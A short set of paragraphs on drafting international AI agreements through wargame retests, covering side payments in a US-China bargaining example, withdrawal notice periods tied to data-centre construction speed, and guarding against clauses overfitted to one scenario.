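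A side payment can make a deal possible when the two sides value the thing being offered differently. In the invented example based on the second AI Futures Project game, Washington wanted at least 90 per cent of future control, and Beijing valued the remaining 10 per cent at slightly less than its fallback. A payment worth the same to both wouldn't help. But suppose Beijing offered minerals that it valued at 0.6 and Washington valued at 1.2. Washington could then accept 88.8 per cent, and the deal would be worth about 10.04 to Beijing after subtracting the value of the minerals, just above its fallback of 10. The margin is tiny, so the retest should also vary how much each side values the minerals.

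Finke's four-month notice period already reflects how quickly someone could build a data centre, and it is shorter than the periods in most of the 86 international agreements he cites for comparison. But he warns that construction could become faster. If it took only two months to build a data centre, a signatory giving four months' notice would still be bound when the outsider's data centre opened. A clause tying the notice period to the fastest recent construction time would require someone to publish that time and the parties to agree on whose figure to use.

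Finally, drafters can fit an agreement too closely to the game that exposed its faults. Players who remember that the smelter was storing aluminium will be more patient the second time, regardless of the new clause. Each retest should therefore use new players, and the designers should keep a few scenarios that the drafters haven't seen. They might test a clause written after the smelter game on a university with missing chips, or a company that refuses to let inspectors into a laboratory. If the clause works only for smelters, the drafters need to revise it again.
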